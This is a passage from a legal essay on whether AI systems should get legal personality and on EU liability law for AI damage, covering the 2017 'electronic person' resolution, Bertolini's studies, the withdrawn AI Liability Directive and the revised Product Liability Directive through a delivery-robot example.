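The objection has a weakness, because a business can create a debtor with no money without AI personality. The courier company could already put its robots into a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary face the claims. Some lawyers propose running AI systems through special operating companies inside a holding company that humans control. Courts and legislatures have ways of dealing with underfunded companies, and they would need the same ones for electronic persons. The liability shield is therefore a good reason to reject a badly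 drafted statute on AI personality, but the better objection to a well-drafted one is that it would achieve little.

### Creating a person or recognizing one

The comparison with companies works only if AI personality would be the kind that companies have. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that much of the literature confuses two very different kinds of legal personality. Companies are "fictional" persons created by law, whereas humans exist anyway and the law only recognizes them. They call this recognition of humans "legal identity", a term taken from the United Nations, and it brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery.

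A state can take away a company's legal personality but not a human being's. A court can dissolve a company, or disregard it and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Alexander and colleagues therefore reject the idea that company-style personality could be a first step for AI, to be upgraded later. They also point out that when a legislature makes a river a legal person, the person is strictly speaking an organization of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. Similarly, setting up a company for an AI system would not make the system itself a person.

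This distinction makes a problem in the 2017 paper clearer. The paper begins with the abilities of AI systems, which it says "act like entities", and these abilities are reasons to recognize something that already exists. But it ends with a status that legislators would define, which is how the law creates a company. If the abilities are decisive, it is hard to see why legislators should be free to choose which rights to grant.

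A lack of assets also counts against legal personality only for persons the law creates, such as companies. A legislature can refuse to create a company that has no money, but a human with no money is still a person. If a future AI system really had a claim to recognition, its lack of money would not defeat that claim, and lawmakers would have to find another way to compensate the people it harmed.

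Alexander and colleagues side with the majority on the AI systems of 2025 and would keep treating them as objects. They accept that this causes some strain, since an owner knows that a dog may bite, whereas an AI system can do harm that neither its maker nor its user intended. But they think that making current systems legal persons would cause more trouble, and that strict, shared and vicarious liability, compulsory insurance and safety rules may be enough. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a car with automated driving, an American court looked at what the driver and the company had done and never treated the car as a possible wrongdoer.

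They expect the object view to fail for some future systems that closely resemble humans. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, but an object cannot marry or inherit. For such systems they call company-style personality "neither durable nor fit for purpose", and tentatively prefer legal identity. Their test is whether the law's rules would still fit together without contradictions, and they do not assume that the systems will be conscious.

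That test gives little guidance about compensation. A system that controls the cranes in a port may have no face and never speak to anyone, but it can injure more people than a companion robot. It would remain an object under their proposal, so injured dockworkers would depend on ordinary liability rules. Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė treated compensation and the question of what a machine deserves together, but the argument has split since 2017. Lawyers who care mainly about compensation have little need for AI personality, and those who still take it seriously increasingly ask what a future machine might deserve.

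### Citations outside law

The two *Government Information Quarterly* articles that cite the paper for general statements about AI do not misrepresent it. The Indian study attributes the risks of AI services to AI replacing humans, citing the 2017 paper and another work. Čerka and his co-authors do warn about accidents, and even about existential threats if people fail to manage the technology, but these warnings come from the introduction and are not what the paper argues for.

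In the article on urban sustainability, the authors cite the 2017 paper only for the last part of a sentence about what AI can do with large amounts of data. They cite another work for the claim that AI can find patterns autonomously. The whole sentence is compatible with the view that an AI system is property.

The publisher's page names five of the 72 citing works, including these two. The other three concern data-driven decisions in public affairs, AI in politics and business, and decision support for electronic government. None of the five titles mentions legal personality, liability or robots. Five works are too few to show how the other 67 use the paper, and the publisher may not have picked them at random. But they do show that some works cite the paper as a convenient reference on AI in general.

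The total is therefore weak evidence that the paper's thesis persuaded anyone. It also does not include Ziemianin, Dešić, or Filipova and Koroteev, who all discuss AI personality in detail.

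## What EU documents cite and what EU law adopted

No EU document on AI liability is so far known to cite either of the two papers. The evidence that they were not cited is strongest for *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study that the Italian private-law specialist Andrea Bertolini wrote for the European Parliament. It lists more than a hundred references, none of them by Čerka, Grigienė or Sirbikytė, and the footnotes to its chapter on legal personality do not name them either.

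The check of the other documents is incomplete. In a follow-up study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability: A European Perspective*, Bertolini (2025) lists writers who think robots or AI systems are more than objects, as the 2017 paper claims. He names Andreas Matthias, Luciano Floridi, David Gunkel and several others, but not Čerka. The first 18 footnotes of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on AI liability do not mention the papers either. It remains open whether the Parliament's 2017 resolution, the 2019 expert group report, the 2024 study by the Parliament's research service or the revised Product Liability Directive cites them. The directive probably does not, because EU legislation hardly ever cites journal articles.

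*Shaping Civil Liability in the Digital Age* (Rimkutė, 2024) compares the Commission's two liability proposals and cites neither of Čerka's papers, even though Rimkutė was preparing a doctoral thesis in Lithuania, at Vilnius University, on compensation for damage caused by AI. Unless someone finds a citation, agreement between the papers and EU law is not evidence that the papers influenced the law.

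### The electronic person

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Among many other things, it asked the Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The 2017 paper appeared in the journal only after this vote. Čerka and his co-authors may have circulated it earlier, but the idea of the electronic person is unlikely to have come from them. The Parliament's file number for the resolution dates from 2015, and Bertolini traces the Parliament's debate to 2014 and 2015. The 2015 paper may have been available in time, but it calls AI a tool, which is nearly the opposite of an electronic person.

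The resolution is closer to the 2015 paper on who pays for damage. The Parliament wanted the owner or operator, meaning whoever controls a robot and benefits from it, to be liable without proof of fault. It also wanted compulsory insurance and a fund for victims who could not find anyone liable. Čerka and colleagues had argued for strict liability in some cases, but their reason was that a tool has no will. The Parliament was more concerned that victims would struggle to prove fault when a machine learns and acts by itself.

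In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission rejected electronic personhood. The experts saw "currently no need" for it, because even harm caused by fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks for which a human or an existing legal person can answer. This contradicts the 2017 paper's view that the law needs to recognize AI systems, but not its view that a legislature could do so. In a list of key findings in the 2025 study, Bertolini writes that the experts proposed electronic personhood, which is the reverse of what he quotes from their report in 2020. This is probably a slip, since later in the 2025 study he cites the same report as rejecting the idea.

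Bertolini took a middle position in 2020. He saw no philosophical, technological or legal reason to treat AI systems as anything but products, however well they learn. In his view, a human has always designed, used or changed the system, so the "responsibility gap" is at most a misperception. But he thought the experts had gone too far in rejecting legal personality for AI systems of every kind. The law gives companies personality for practical reasons, and he argued that the same reasons might apply to some classes of AI.

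Bertolini's example is an AI system that advises many customers over the internet. Other firms retrain it for particular clients, and it also changes through use. If it gives disastrous advice, a customer may be unable to find out which firm caused the mistake. Bertolini would normally name one strictly liable party in advance. Where it is hard to say which party that should be, his recommendation 20 allows that class of systems to be made legal persons instead. The customer would sue the system, which would pay from its own capital and insurance. The firms behind it would hold shares in it and divide its profits and losses in proportion.

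Bertolini admits that the firms could achieve much the same by setting up an ordinary company, but he replies that they may not want to. A chipmaker, for example, has little reason to share profits and liabilities with a software developer, and a statute could force them into one entity. This is a better reply than most to the objection that company law is already enough. The statute would still have to set each firm's share, which is not much easier than dividing the blame after an accident. But the firms would argue about that among themselves, and the customer would not have to wait for the result.

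The expert group had also warned that an electronic person would work as a cap on liability, which victims would try to get around by suing the humans behind it. Bertolini replied that the law already caps liability for aircraft and nuclear installations.

He therefore accepts something close to the 2017 paper's conclusion, that a legislature could create a limited status, but rejects its claim that AI systems are no longer objects. He is closer to the 2015 paper when he writes that whoever benefits from using something should also bear the consequences, and he thinks vicarious liability and similar rules could already apply to the owners and users of advanced technology. By 2025 he had lost most of his interest in personality as an answer to liability. He thought strict liability and insurance would work better for any foreseeable technology, and that personality might be more useful in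 areas such as capital markets and intellectual property.

### A rule against blaming the machine

In October 2020 the Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation that would make people and companies liable for AI. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could prove they were not at fault, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed updates.

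Neither kind of operator could avoid liability by arguing that the harm came from "an autonomous activity, device or process" driven by its system. The courier company, for example, could not have blamed the delivery robot's choice of route for the accident with the pedestrian. The Parliament thus wrote the most useful part of the tool view into a draft law, but the Commission did not take up the proposal.

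### The two proposals of 2022

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead. One would revise the 1985 rules on defective products. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would leave national fault-based liability in place and make claims easier to prove. *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing for the Parliament, describes the aim as giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

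In its impact assessment, the European Commission also examined strict liability for certain uses of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance, but its proposal did not include strict liability. The assessment named delivery robots among the systems that would be difficult to handle under the existing rules, because they move through crowded, unpredictable places and typically rely on machine learning. The Commission acknowledged that no court had yet decided a case of this kind, since most such systems were not on the market.

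Rimkutė sets out the main differences between the two proposals:

| | Revised Product Liability Directive, as proposed | AI Liability Directive, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Physical products and software, including AI | AI systems only |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability under EU law | Fault under national law |
| Possible defendants | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain | Manufacturers, business users and consumers |
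| Damage | Death, injury, damage to property, loss of data | Potentially also breaches of fundamental rights |
| Access to the defendant's evidence | Only after the victim has sued | Before a claim for damages, but only for high-risk AI |
| National rules that favour victims more | Not allowed | Allowed |

The AI Liability Directive would have mattered to the pedestrian mainly if she sued the courier company. She would still have had to prove the company was at fault, for instance because nobody had looked at the robot's new routes for three weeks. Under ordinary rules, she would then have to show that this failure caused the robot to use the passage, which is difficult if nobody can explain how it plans its routes. The proposal would have let a court presume this link if it was reasonably likely, leaving the company to disprove it.

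If the robot was not high-risk AI, the presumption would have applied only if the pedestrian convinced the court that proving the link was excessively difficult, and the proposal would have given her no right to demand the company's records. If it was high-risk, she could have asked for the records before deciding whether to claim damages. If the company defied a court order to hand them over, the court would have presumed it careless until it proved otherwise.

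Rimkutė objects that some systems outside the high-risk category, such as self-driving transport, are just as dangerous as those inside it. She also criticizes the exclusion of cases where a human makes the final decision based on an AI system's advice. A company could have avoided the directive by having an employee approve every recommendation without reading it. Both objections seem right, and the gap identified in the first would probably have affected the pedestrian directly.

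### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Parliament and the Council approved the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the manufacturer supplied the delivery robot in November 2026 and it hit the pedestrian a year later, the older rules would still apply, because the date the product reached the market determines which rules apply.

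Suppose instead that the robot reached the market in 2027. The pedestrian could sue the manufacturer, or the maker of a defective component such as the navigation software, since software now counts as a product. Importers, authorized representatives, distributors and firms that store and ship goods can also be liable under certain conditions, which helps the pedestrian if the manufacturer is on another continent. The courier company would not be liable under these rules merely for using the robot.

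The injured person would still have to prove that a defect in the robot caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect arose only after the sale. The revised rules remove this defence where the defect comes from software, updates or machine learning under the manufacturer's control. Rimkutė points out that the proposal did not specify how far this control extends when a product keeps learning after installation. If the robot learned only from the courier company's own trips, and the manufacturer never saw the data, the two sides would probably argue about whether the manufacturer controlled that learning.

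Once the pedestrian has sued and given the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's route records and test results. Rimkutė would have preferred a right to request evidence earlier, because a victim who has to sue first pays higher court fees and cannot easily judge whether the case is worth bringing or settling. The evidence may also be hard to use. In Bertolini's example, a driver's robotic hand misreads a nerve signal and causes a crash. The manufacturer could disclose every signal the hand ever recorded, and the victim would have to pay someone to find the misread one.

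The directive eases this problem with several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use.
- The court presumes that a proven defect caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.
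- If technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the pedestrian only has to show that it is likely.

The last presumption would probably help her most. A robot that drives into a wall has obviously malfunctioned, but this one was doing its job when it took the shortcut. Unless it broke a specific safety rule, she would have to argue that its route planning is too complex for her to explain and that a defect probably caused the accident. The manufacturer could reply that the planning is not so hard to understand, or that even a well-designed robot sometimes collides with people.

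The manufacturer could also use the development-risk defence, which the legislators kept, if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Rimkutė found the proposal unclear about which date applies when a manufacturer keeps updating a product. If the robot went on sale in January, a safer version followed in March and the accident happened in May, a court might judge it by the standards of any of those months. Like Soyer and Tettenborn, she suggests comparing AI with a competent human. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry that it had mistaken for a distant bridge. An average driver would not have made that error, so the comparison would not depend on the state of the technology.

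The directive supports the 2015 paper's claim that strict liability applies to some damage caused by AI. But producers had been strictly liable for defective products since 1985, and the EU extended that rule to software. Čerka and colleagues start with the person on whose behalf the computer acts, here most naturally the courier company, whereas the directive holds the robot's makers and suppliers liable, and only if the robot was defective. National law still governs the courier company's own liability and may require fault.

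### The withdrawal and the case for operator liability

The AI Liability Directive would have covered part of that gap, but it never became law. In a study of 19 September 2024, the Parliament's research service recommended giving the directive a wider scope and including strict liability, as Agence Europe reported in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The service also thought the Commission had not analysed the policy options well enough, according to the law firm Linklaters in *Tackling AI liability*.

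The Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in the work programme it presented on 11 February 2025, because there was no agreement on a final text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU had proposed many digital rules in recent years and needed to simplify them first. In the Parliament, Axel Voss, who was in charge of the file in the legal affairs committee, wanted to continue, while the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Bertolini's second study, which the Parliament published on 24 July 2025, still describes the withdrawal as planned. The Commission has since dropped the proposal, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes in *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

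Bertolini considered the proposal as it stood worse than having no directive, because national courts would have had to fit its presumptions into very different fault rules, and because it would have delayed anything better. He prefers strict liability for whoever controls a high-risk AI system and benefits from it economically, which is close to what the Parliament had asked for in 2020. To match the terms of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the safety of AI, he would accept holding both the provider and the business that uses the system liable. Their only general defence would be an event beyond anyone's control.

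His main reason is that liability under the revised Product Liability Directive still depends on a defect. As machines take over more work, they will cause accidents even when nobody can show that their design was unsafe, and he does not think victims should bear those losses. He also expects claims against producers to remain too expensive to bring over small losses. In 2020 he found that cases under the old directive mostly involved simple products, serious harm or business claimants. The pedestrian's broken wrist might justify paying for an expert report on the robot's software, but a scratched car door would not.

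A courier company is better able to deal with a faulty robot than anyone the robot injures. If its robots injure ten people in the same way, the company can investigate once, then recover the compensation it pays from the manufacturer or switch suppliers. It can also buy insurance and add the premium to its delivery prices. Bertolini adds that without an EU rule, each member state will develop its own. Germany already has a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI.

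Bertolini's proposal comes closer to the 2015 paper than anything the EU has adopted, because the person the system works for would pay. His reasons are different and better, because he only has to claim that the company controls the risk, profits from it and can spread the cost, not that a machine lacks a will.

Bertolini's proposal would make the company liable even if the robot was not defective and nobody had been careless, the kind of rule that Soyer and Tettenborn consider unworkable. Insurance is supposed to make this liability bearable, but in 2020 Bertolini warned that a general duty to insure would discourage new technology if insurers lacked the data to assess the risk. He had also called distinctions based on expected risk "insufficient and unnecessary" and wanted separate rules for technologies such as drones, cars and medical systems, but in 2025 he adopted the high-risk category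 so that the liability rules would match the AI Act. If self-driving transport falls outside that category, as Rimkutė says, a delivery robot may too, and the pedestrian would still have to rely on national law to claim against the courier company.
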